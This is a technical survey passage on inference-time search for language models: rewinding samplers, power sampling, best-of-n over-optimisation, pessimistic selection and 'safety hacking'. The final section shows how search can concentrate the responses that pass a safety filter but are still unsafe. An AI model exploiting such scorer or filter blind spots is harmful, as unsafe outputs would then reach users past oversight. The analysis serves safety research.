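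*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that no method can do much better in general. With exact scores, a program can sample from the target using $H$ queries to the scorer. If the scores may be wrong by a constant factor, some targets require nearly $H^2$ queries. This settles a question that Thomas Hayes and Alistair Sinclair posed in 2010. The theorem is about sampling in the right proportions, so it does not rule out faster ways to find a single good response.

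Keeping scores within a constant factor of the truth becomes harder as text gets longer. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) measure how inconsistent a scorer is from one step to the next. They prove that for a response of $T$ steps, the computation needed can still grow exponentially with $T$ unless this inconsistency is at most about $1/T$. Over 100 steps, errors of 1% per step can compound to a factor of 2.7, and errors of 10% to almost 14,000.

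Trained scorers may be accurate only on average, and may also be wrong about finished responses. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case, that the search makes most good responses rarer than they should be by at most a factor roughly proportional to $H$. The proven bound on the number of steps grows as $H^5$. Even this weaker guarantee requires the scorer to be accurate on the beginnings of good responses. A scorer can be right about almost everything a base model usually writes and still be useless on the rare beginnings that lead to good responses. This is a serious problem when coverage is low, because researchers often train scorers on the base model's ordinary output.

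### The walk in practice

Rohatgi and colleagues also tested their method on brackets, this time with a model trained mostly on square brackets. The model had to complete a string that began with 16 round brackets. They trained the scorer on 10,000 of the model's completions and drew 3,000 completions with each method.

| Method | Correct | Average steps | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
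| Base model alone | 2.8% | 17 | 43 |
| Guided, no rewinding | 58.0% | 17 | 132 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 97.5% | 136 | 18 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 393 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 78 | 120 |

Adding rewinding to guided generation raised accuracy from 58.0% to 93.2%, but took 23 times as many steps. With exact scores, the walk would have averaged $17^2$, or 289, steps. Momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, removed most of the extra steps. Keeping the best of eight candidates at each token was slightly more accurate than either version of VGB, but it kept producing the same few strings, so it would suit someone who needed one correct string but not someone who wanted variety.

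The scores usually fell soon after a mistake, well before the end of the string, so the program could use them to decide when to go back. But the advantage depended on the scorer's input. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote Python test cases, VGB was more accurate than forward-only guidance if the scorer used the model's internal activity averaged over the whole response so far, but not if it used only the activity at the last token.

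For the stories without the letter "e", VGB used only the rule itself and a setting for how readily to go back, so it needed no trained scorer. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than the forward-only method's across a range of settings. In all these experiments, the program stopped at the first finished response to save time. The theorem does not cover this shortcut, which can bias the mix of responses.

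### How much of this applies to RAIN?

RAIN benefits from the same basic mechanism, because it looks at some of the text that follows a choice before committing to it. But its judge and search rule do not meet the conditions of these theorems.

The theorems need a score that approximates the chance of a good ending. RAIN has the base model judge whether the text so far is harmful, but harmless text can still have no good ending. Averaging these judgments over several continuations probably brings RAIN's values closer to the chance of a good ending. Li and colleagues measured how often the judgments agreed with GPT-4's, but this does not show how well the judgments predicted the rest of the response.

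The main guarantee also requires exact scores for finished responses. A program can supply these for brackets or code, but RAIN relies on the base model's judgment even for finished responses. If the model consistently rates a certain kind of harmful response as harmless, rewinding will not correct the error.

VGB and RAIN also use different search rules. VGB can delete everything back to the first token, while RAIN cannot undo a branch once it has added it to the response. RAIN also tends to choose the highest-scoring branches instead of sampling in the target proportions. The theorems therefore help explain why RAIN might work, but they don't guarantee the quality of its responses or limit how much computation it needs.

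### When to start again

Starting again is often good enough when the base model usually succeeds. If each of ten blocks is acceptable 95% of the time, about 60% of whole responses are acceptable. On average, resampling whole responses then takes about 17 block draws and fewer than two judgments, while redrawing individual blocks takes about 10.5 draws and ten or more judgments.

Restarting also works well when a program can reliably check finished responses. In the bracket experiment, guided generation without rewinding was correct 58.0% of the time and took 17 steps. With a perfect final checker, repeating it until it succeeded would take about 29 steps on average, compared with 393 for one run of VGB. This method could still produce a distorted mix of correct strings.

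Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with restarting the base model without guidance on 12 difficult bracket prompts, and VGB needed fewer steps on ten of them. On the prompt that was hardest for the base model, VGB took 441 steps and restarting took 981. On the easiest, VGB took 315 and restarting took 276.

Restarts can also run in parallel, unlike the moves of a single random walk. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhu and Lu analyse, is a compromise. It extends many partial responses in parallel and, after each step, tends to copy high-scoring ones and drop low-scoring ones, which preserves good beginnings without rewinding. According to Golowich and colleagues, the total work still grows roughly as $H^2$, but it takes about $H$ parallel rounds.

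## Can a base model reason better by using only its own probabilities?

RAIN needs a prompt specifying what the base model should look for, and VGB needs a rule or a trained scorer. A search could instead score each text by the probability the base model gives it. Early evidence was discouraging, since Chen, Tworek and colleagues gained little by choosing programs this way. But in October 2025, Karan and Du reported in *Reasoning with Sampling* that a search using only these probabilities brought frozen base models close to versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

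Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a base model, meaning it concentrates probability on solutions the model already favoured. If so, a program might get a similar effect by sharpening the model's distribution directly.

### Sharpening whole texts

The power distribution raises the probability of every complete text to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

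$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}.$$

If one text is twice as probable as another under the base model, it becomes 16 times as probable at $\alpha = 4$, the value used in most of the experiments.

Low-temperature sampling raises each next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ by dividing the logits by $\tau$, and it rescales the results at every token. The power distribution rescales only once, over complete texts. Suppose a model writes ab with probability 0.44, and ba and bb with probability 0.28 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favors texts that start with a, giving them a weight of $0.44^2 = 0.194$, compared with $0.28^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.157$ for texts that start with b. Squaring the probabilities of the first letter, as low-temperature sampling does when $\tau = 1/2$, favors b, with a weight of $0.56^2 = 0.314$ compared with 0.194 for a.

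| | Starts with a | Starts with b |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 56% |
| Low temperature, $\tau = 0.5$ | 38% | 62% |
| Power distribution, $\alpha = 2$ | 55% | 45% |

Low temperature makes "ab" rarer, even though it is the most probable text, because it favors the more likely first letter. That letter is "b", but only because two less probable texts both start with it.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that a single factor accounts for the difference. Under the power distribution, the next token $v$ has a probability proportional to

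$$p(v \mid \text{prefix})^\alpha \times \mathbb{E}\left[p(\text{rest} \mid \text{prefix}, v)^{\alpha - 1}\right],$$

where the average is over the ways the base model might finish the text. The first part is low-temperature sampling. The second is large when the model would be confident about what follows. In the example it is 1 after a, since b always follows, and 0.5 after b, which turns 0.314 into 0.157.

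In their example, a model answers "2 + 2" either by planning, with probability 0.4, or by guessing, with probability 0.6. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%, so ordinary sampling is right 71% of the time. At $\alpha = 4$, low-temperature sampling guesses more often and is right about 74% of the time, while sampling from the power distribution is right 86% of the time. However, the example assumes that the confident route is the correct one. If planning led to 5 with the same 95% probability, the power distribution would favour 5.

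The power distribution is also a special case of the target of guided decoding, $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. This target equals $p(y)^\alpha$ when the reward $r$ is the model's own log-probability and $\beta = 1/(\alpha - 1)$. The average in Ji and colleagues' formula then has the same role as the soft value and is infeasible to compute for the same reason.

### Rewinding without a judge

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution approximately, with a Markov chain much like Faria and Smith's QAlign. The program likewise rewrites the end of a draft from a random position, but it samples the new ending from the base model at temperature $1/\alpha$. It replaces the old draft $y$ with the new draft $y'$ with probability

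$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha}{p(y)^\alpha} \times \frac{q(\text{old ending})}{q(\text{new ending})}\right),$$

where $q$ is the probability of writing that ending at temperature $1/\alpha$. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The first fraction favours drafts that the base model finds more probable. The second stops a draft from gaining an advantage merely because the program proposes it often.

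In the two-letter example, suppose the draft is ba and the program rewrites it from the first letter. If the new draft is ab, the ratio is 2 and the program always accepts it. The reverse change has a ratio of 1/2, so the program accepts it half the time.

A chain over a long response could take an impractical number of steps to settle, so the program builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens. It writes a block, attempts ten rewrites, then adds another block. Unlike in RAIN, a rewrite can start anywhere in the draft, including the first token. The program never prompts the model to judge whether the text is correct, and it uses no reward model or answer key.

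The extra computation grows with the length of the response. Each rewrite regenerates about half of the draft on average, so with $N$ rewrites per block of $B$ tokens, a response of $T$ tokens requires generating about $NT/4B$ times as many tokens as usual. Responses to mathematics problems average 679 tokens, and at that length the multiple is 8.84. By the same formula, it would be 40 for a response of 3,072 tokens, the maximum in these experiments.

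### What it added

The main tests used two base models and three benchmarks: MATH500 (500 MATH problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems), and GPQA (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The last row shows models that other researchers trained on MATH problems with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. All figures are the percentage correct with one final response per problem.

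| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature, $\tau = 0.25$ | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling, $\alpha = 4$ | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

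Power sampling raised the mathematics model's MATH500 score by 25.2 points. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, accounted for 19.4 of those points, and the rewriting added the other 5.8. Across both models, the rewriting added 6 to 8 points on MATH500, 6 to 10 on HumanEval and 2 to 4 on GPQA, where 2 points is only four questions.

The lead over reinforcement learning on HumanEval is less impressive than it looks, because the reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, not programming ones. The largest lead was on Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is not a base model. Power sampling scored 73.2% and the trained version 13.4%, but ordinary sampling from the model before that training scored 21.3%, so the training had made it worse at programming. The lead also does not appear in every model family. When Ji and colleagues ran the same sampler on DeepSeek-Math-7B, it scored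 47.0% on HumanEval, below the trained version's 52.4%.

Karan and Du also tested sharpening on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures general helpfulness. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7.1% to 8.6%, slightly above the trained version's 7.6%. Sharpening evidently improves a base model's general helpfulness much less than its performance in mathematics or code.

### Faster versions

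Several groups sped up the sampler in 2026. Ji and colleagues estimate the factor in their formula by generating several short continuations of each candidate and checking how probable they are. With the mathematics model, their method took 0.22 minutes per MATH500 problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for the original sampler, and scored 75.8%, one point higher than the original.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo with 64 partial responses, each weighted by how well it fits the power distribution. On MATH500, this took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation, depending on the model, while the original sampler took 16 to 28 times as long. The method still computes 64 responses, so most of the saving is in waiting time rather than computation.

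Two other versions choose more carefully where to rewind. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, cut the draft where the entropy of the next-token probabilities jumps, since a jump often marks a decision such as which method of proof to use. In their tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 79.0% on MATH500 with these cuts, compared with 73.1% with random cuts. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, skip rewriting in blocks where the model is confident throughout. Their method ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original and had the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine comparisons.

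### Sampling or selecting?

Better results from these samplers do not show that the power distribution is a good target. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026) that the samplers do not reach it with practical amounts of compute. They ran Karan and Du's chain for 400 rewrites. As $\alpha$ rose, the chain increasingly got stuck at high-probability drafts instead of moving among them, and its decisions resembled those of a program that just moves towards more probable text. Power-SMC's weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that its 64 partial responses were worth only about eight equally weighted ones. By the end, the responses had only six distinct beginnings among them, and their probabilities barely changed with $\alpha$.

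The estimates that Ji and colleagues use have a similar weakness. The log probability of a long continuation can differ by hundreds of nats between samples, so one continuation accounts for nearly all of the average. In effect, the program picks the candidate with the most probable continuation.

If the samplers mostly select probable text, a simpler method should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling with the base model's log-probability as the score, drawing the candidates at a temperature of 0.25. They also tested a version that generates 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. This is a form of blockwise search with probability in place of a reward model. The table gives accuracy on MATH500; only the first model is a base model.

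| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best-of-n, total log-probability | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-n, average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keeping the most probable every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |

On the base model, Power-SMC scored 7.5 points higher than low-temperature sampling. Choosing among complete responses by average log-probability achieved 4.1 points of that gain, and the periodic selection achieved 6.9. Discarding improbable text early therefore seems to help, but weighting text by the exact power of its probability seems to add little. On GPQA, no method beat low-temperature sampling by more than one point on the base model.

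Best-of-n did worse in earlier comparisons. Azizi and colleagues reported 67.0% for the most probable of 64 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, and 71.5% for Power-SMC. But they seem to have ranked responses by total log-probability, which the table shows can be much worse than ranking by average log-probability. Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison, ranking by the average and giving best-of-n at least as many tokens as their own sampler. Their sampler scored higher in all six settings when best-of-n drew ordinary samples, and in five of six when it drew low-temperature ones. A good sampler therefore keeps some advantage over selecting complete responses. The remaining advantage of rewinding is uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues did not test the periodic selection that nearly matched Power-SMC, and Talwar and colleagues' accuracy results do not include Karan and Du's sampler or the entropy-based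 one.

### What happens closer to the target

Talwar and colleagues then trained a small addition to the model's weights so that its output would match the power distribution, raising $\alpha$ in stages from 1.5 to 4. This tests whether the power distribution is worth aiming for, although it no longer searches a frozen model.

The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, better than any of the samplers. The trained Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 43.6% on MATH500, below Power-SMC. During training, the Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into producing very short texts, and the researchers reported no score for it.

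The definition of the power distribution explains why this can happen. Suppose a base model gives an answer without explanation 1% of the time, always in the same words. The other 99% of the time, it writes out its reasoning in one of a million ways, each with a probability of about one in a million. Even at $\alpha = 2$, the unexplained answer gets 99% of the power distribution, because sharpening depends on the probability of each individual text, and every worked solution is far less probable than the unexplained answer. Exact searches for the most probable translation returned empty strings for a related reason.

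Karan and Du's sampler did not collapse into very short responses, which averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers avoid very short texts because they fail to converge. That is plausible, but they saw the collapse in only one base model. Their training method may also have contributed, since it tends to settle on a few highly probable kinds of text. An instruction-tuned model rarely answers a mathematics problem without showing its work, which may be why the same target worked for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

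### Voting after sharpening

Majority voting, which doesn't use the model's probabilities, is a strong alternative to power sampling. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the most common answer among 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 78.9% of MATH500 problems, compared with 74.8% for power sampling and 78.5% for the model trained by reinforcement learning. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that sharpening the distribution before voting often does harm.

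Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through three different solutions, each with probability 0.10, and one wrong answer through a single solution with probability 0.14. The remaining probability is spread thinly over a huge number of other texts, all with different wrong answers. At $\alpha = 4$, those other texts together have almost no probability.

| | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer | Everything else |
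|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| Power distribution, $\alpha = 4$ | 44% | 56% | about 0% |

Sharpening makes a single sample more likely to be correct here, but it changes the majority vote from the right answer to the wrong one. This happens because voting adds up different routes to the same answer, while sharpening strengthens the single most probable route.

A fixed $\alpha$ can also adjust the vote slightly on one problem and let a single response decide it on another. At $\alpha = 4$, a gap of one nat between two log-probabilities multiplies the odds between the two texts by about 20, and a gap of ten nats multiplies them by about ten trillion.

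Yang and colleagues tested this with three models on three benchmarks, drawing eight responses to each problem. Weighting the votes by the power distribution lowered the score in seven of the nine cases. In the worst case, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's accuracy on recent olympiad mathematics problems fell from 34.1% with equal votes to 15.7%, below the 21.5% accuracy of a single ordinary sample. Basing the weights on each response's rank instead of its raw probability, and limiting the advantage of the top-ranked responses, brought the score back up to 33.1%.

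These experiments reweighted eight ordinary samples and did not run Karan and Du's sampler. Because the responses' total log-probabilities differed by many nats, weighting them was almost the same as picking the response with the highest total, which was the weaker kind of best-of-n in Talwar and colleagues' tests. All three models ran in a chat format, and one was explicitly a reasoning model. The results are a good reason for caution about combining sharpening with voting, but they do not contradict the gains Karan and Du measured for single responses from base models.

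### Why the reported gains differ

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Karan and Du's sampler on newer base models and found much smaller improvements. They used the same $\alpha$, 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, and allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Their tests included the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. They averaged all scores over eight runs, except those for greedy decoding and reinforcement learning.

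| Benchmark and base model | Greedy decoding | Sampling at $\tau = 0.6$ | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

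The gains of about 2.5 points on MATH500 are much smaller than Karan and Du's 20 to 25, mostly because they were measured from a higher baseline. Zhou and colleagues also ran the original sampler on the Qwen3-8B base model and scored 79.5% on MATH500, almost the same as Zhang and colleagues' 78.5%. Zhou and colleagues reported a 21-point improvement over sampling at a temperature of 1, which scored 58.5%. Zhang and colleagues compared the sampler with a temperature of 0.6, excluding the least probable tokens at each step, which scored 76.0%. At temperature 1, a base model occasionally draws an improbable token, which can derail a long calculation. Much of power sampling's improvement comes from avoiding these errors, and a lower temperature avoids most of them with less computation.

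The comparison with reinforcement learning depends just as much on which trained model is used. The one in Karan and Du's main test wrote 671-token responses on MATH500, hardly longer than the base model's 600. Zhang and colleagues' trained 4B model wrote about 6,500 tokens per AIME problem, twice as many as its base model, and scored 11 points higher than power sampling on MATH500. Power sampling favours texts with high total probability, so it is unlikely to produce a similar increase in length. In Zhang and colleagues' study, using the trained model's token at only about 4% of positions recovered most of that model's gain on AIME.

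On AIME, power sampling sometimes did worse than greedy decoding, and its long responses often failed. For the 4B model, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a search for probable text tends to keep it. The blocks were also 512 tokens long, compared with 192 in the original experiments, but each still got ten rewrites. This may have left the sampler further from its target.

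Zhou and colleagues did find a gain on the 2026 AIME, averaging over 64 runs. The Qwen3-8B base model scored 3.2% at temperature 1, 6.4% at temperature 0.25, 9.5% with the original sampler and 10.3% with their own. On average, the original sampler solved about one more problem out of 30 than low temperature did. This does not refute Zhang and colleagues' results, because Zhou and colleagues used different problems and prompts and a shorter limit, but it does suggest that there is a gain in some settings.

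One would expect the method to struggle on hard problems. With power sampling, the 4B model solved 400 MATH500 problems at least once in eight runs, compared with 408 with ordinary sampling. Power sampling made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but did not increase the number it could solve. When the base model's most probable solutions are wrong, which happens more often on competition problems, sharpening makes the wrong answers more common.

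## When does more search make the result worse?

Sampling more responses helps only while the highest scores go to good responses. Suppose that 5% of a base model's responses are good, and that another 0.1% are bad but score higher than anything else. The remaining 94.9% are poor and score below the good ones. Best-of-n returns a good response if its samples include at least one good response and none of the high-scoring bad ones. The chance of drawing no high-scoring bad response is $0.999^n$. This includes the runs in which every response is poor, which have probability $0.949^n$, so the chance of returning a good response is

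$$0.999^n - 0.949^n.$$

| $n$ | Good response | High-scoring bad response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 59% |
| 50 | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| 100 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | about 0% |

The chance of a good response peaks at 91% when $n$ is 77. After that, extra samples mostly make it more likely that a bad response gets the highest score. The average score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the scores would see steady improvement. This is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where raising the score lowers the true reward.

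This scorer would do extremely well on an ordinary test. Given two random responses, it can rank them wrongly only if at least one is a high-scoring bad response, which happens in 0.2% of pairs. But best-of-n with a large $n$ depends almost entirely on how the scorer ranks the highest-scoring responses, and an ordinary test contains few of them.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller models to imitate it. As they gave a smaller model more samples to choose from, the large model's score for the response it selected rose and then fell, following $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results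 for up to 60,000.

More search can improve the result even when the scorer is imperfect. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Gao and colleagues show that a response scoring 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better. With more search, average quality therefore keeps rising, but only half as much as the score. Quality falls only if the scorer's mistakes are especially common or large among the highest scores.

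### A limit on every search

Huang and colleagues ask how much damage a scorer's errors can do. They call the true quality of a response $r^*$ and the scorer's estimate $\hat r$, and measure the error $\varepsilon^2$ as the average of $(\hat r - r^*)^2$ over the base model's ordinary responses. They then compare the base model's distribution $p$ with a better one, $\pi^*$, using the coverage coefficient:

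$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is how many times more often $\pi^*$ gives its responses than the base model does, on average. A higher $C$ means worse coverage. If $\pi^*$ gives only the good 5% of the base model's responses, in their original proportions, each becomes 20 times as common, so $C = 20$.

The coefficient matters because the error is an average over ordinary responses, while a search tries to return rare ones. If all of a scorer's error fell on the good 5%, the squared error there would be 20 times the average. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any search algorithm, there is a case with this error and coverage in which the algorithm falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least

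$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose good responses have a true quality of 1 and all others have 0, and the scorer is right about everything except the bad 0.1%, which it scores as 2. Then $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001 \times 2^2 = 0.004$, and the bound is $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{20 \times 0.004}$, or about 0.07. In the worst case for this error and coverage, any algorithm loses at least 7% of the possible quality. A particular case may be easier, but extra computation does not lower the bound. Lowering it requires a more accurate scorer or a base model that gives good responses more often.

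### Why best-of-n declines

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall by roughly

$$\frac{R\,C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of not drawing a good enough response, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is the cost of the scorer's mistakes. It grows because best-of-n can make a response up to $n$ times as common as it was in the base model, including a response that the scorer badly overrates. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow this way.

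Best-of-n has only one setting, $n$, and raising it to reach rarer good responses also risks rarer mistakes. Even with the best $n$, its worst-case shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method's is proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues' alternative limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability, however many samples the program draws. It has a second setting, $\beta$, for how cautious to be:

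1. Draw $n$ responses and score them.
2. Give each response the weight $\max\big(0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\big)$, choosing the cutoff $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the responses in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The third step is called rejection sampling. A response's weight is what its probability is multiplied by, so responses below the cutoff, which have zero weight, end up with zero probability. Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it guards against mistaken high scores.

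With the scores in the example and $\beta = 0.052$, the cutoff is 0. Good responses become about 19 times as common and make up 96% of the output. The high-scoring bad responses become about 38 times as common but are still only 4% of the output. Drawing a million samples would not change these shares, whereas best-of-n with a million samples would almost always return a bad response.

The exponential weights $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ used in guided decoding do much worse here. The scorer rates bad responses one point above good ones and good responses one point above poor ones, so any $\beta$ that favours good over poor also favours bad over good by the same factor. At the best $\beta$, only 45% of responses are good. This result depends on how much the scorer overrates the bad responses, but it illustrates Huang and colleagues' theorem that a KL penalty can fail to reach the best possible guarantee,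 however strong the penalty is.

Pessimistic selection still needs a well-chosen $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.152$ the method is too cautious, and only 36% of responses are good. At 0.006 it returns a bad response 18% of the time, and at 0.001 or below it always does. The best value depends on the coverage and the scorer's error, and the user may not know either.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K. They sampled about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew sets of 8,192 from them. The table shows the change in Mistral-7B's accuracy compared with a single sample, with the reward models in order of size. These changes are relative, so a drop of 12.1% would take an accuracy of 50% to about 44%.

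| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, best-of-n improved accuracy at first, then made it worse than not searching. Pessimism prevented that loss but improved accuracy little, since it cannot supply information that the reward model lacks. With ARMO-RM, pessimism lowered accuracy by about ten points. The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but held $n$ at 8,192.

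They looked at one question in detail, using answers from Gemma-2-2B. ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so with enough samples, best-of-$n$ would be right every time. A larger $n$ is therefore not harmful in itself. Their theory predicts that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ should be nearly optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. They expect pessimism to help more on finer measures, such as whether a whole proof is correct.

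### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use "hacking threshold" for the point where true quality peaks. Beyond it, the score and the KL divergence keep rising while quality falls. In the example above, the threshold is 77 samples. "Hacking" describes the effect of the selection and does not imply that the model intends it.

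They describe four ways that quality can change as $n$ grows, depending on whether higher-scoring responses are better or worse at each end of the ranking.

| As $n$ grows, average quality | Among the lowest scores, a higher score means | Among the highest scores, a higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving | Better quality | Better quality |
| Improves, then declines (hacking) | Better quality | Worse quality |
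| Declines, then improves ("grokking") | Worse quality | Better quality |
| Declines from the start | Worse quality | Worse quality |

These four curves cover every case in which quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. The paper states that they cover any bounded measure of quality, but this is too broad. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of responses are good, as are those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and the rest are bad. The chance of returning a good response is then $0.5^n + 0.999^n - 0.9^n$, which falls from 60% at $n = 1$ to 39% at $n = 3$, rises to 95% at $n = 50$ and falls to 37% at $n = 1{,}000$.

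Finding the threshold requires measuring the true quality of some responses, perhaps with a judge too expensive to use on all of them. Khalaf and colleagues' program, HedgeTune, takes responses that have both this measurement and the score used in the search, and calculates where average true quality stops improving. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which favors high-scoring responses but doesn't always choose the highest.

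One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, generated with Pythia-1.4B, and an artificial score that was accurate except among the top 5%, where worse responses scored higher. From about 50 samples onwards, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on preference labels, with 25% label noise in some runs. Where true reward rose to a peak and then fell as samples were added, tuning recovered the peak. Where a reward model consistently preferred worse responses, the best setting was not to select at all.

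A threshold calculated over many prompts is an average, so it can be too high for some of them. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know the safe number of samples for an individual prompt.

### When mistakes pass a safety filter

A developer might try to prevent harm by adding a separate safety model as a filter. The program draws $N$ responses, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward among the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how this can make the filter's mistakes more common among the returned responses. They define safety hacking as returning a response that passes the filter but is unsafe.

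Suppose that 1% of all responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. By the same arithmetic as in the opening example, the chance of returning one from $N$ samples is at least $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for 500. If a better filter passes fewer unsafe responses but those still get the highest rewards, the chance approaches 100% more slowly as $N$ grows.

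In a simulation, the filter correctly rejected 60% of candidates. Another 39% were safe and passed, and 1% were unsafe and passed. Safe responses had a true reward of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for unsafe ones, but the reward model's errors were spread five times as widely for unsafe responses, so some of them got very high scores. The unsafe share of returned responses rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the responses that passed kept the share near its starting level, so the filter's mistakes alone did not cause the increase.

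The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and adversarial attacks. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3 and used HarmBench's separate classifier to judge which were actually unsafe. When they used the Beaver reward model to choose among the responses that passed the filter, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

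With 256 samples, 1.6% of results were unsafe with either reward model because every response that passed the filter was unsafe. Another 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork were unsafe because the reward model ranked an unsafe response above a safe one. Both reward models received the same filtered responses, so the difference came from how they ranked them.

Wachi and colleagues also tried a version of pessimistic selection, which limits how far the search can concentrate on the filter's mistakes but cannot identify them. If 1% of the responses that pass are unsafe, and the coverage coefficient relative to that group is 2, the method can return an unsafe response up to 11% of the time. That limit holds for any number of samples, but it is not very reassuring. With Skywork, pessimistic selection returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n, because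 it relied less on a reward model that happened to favour safe responses.

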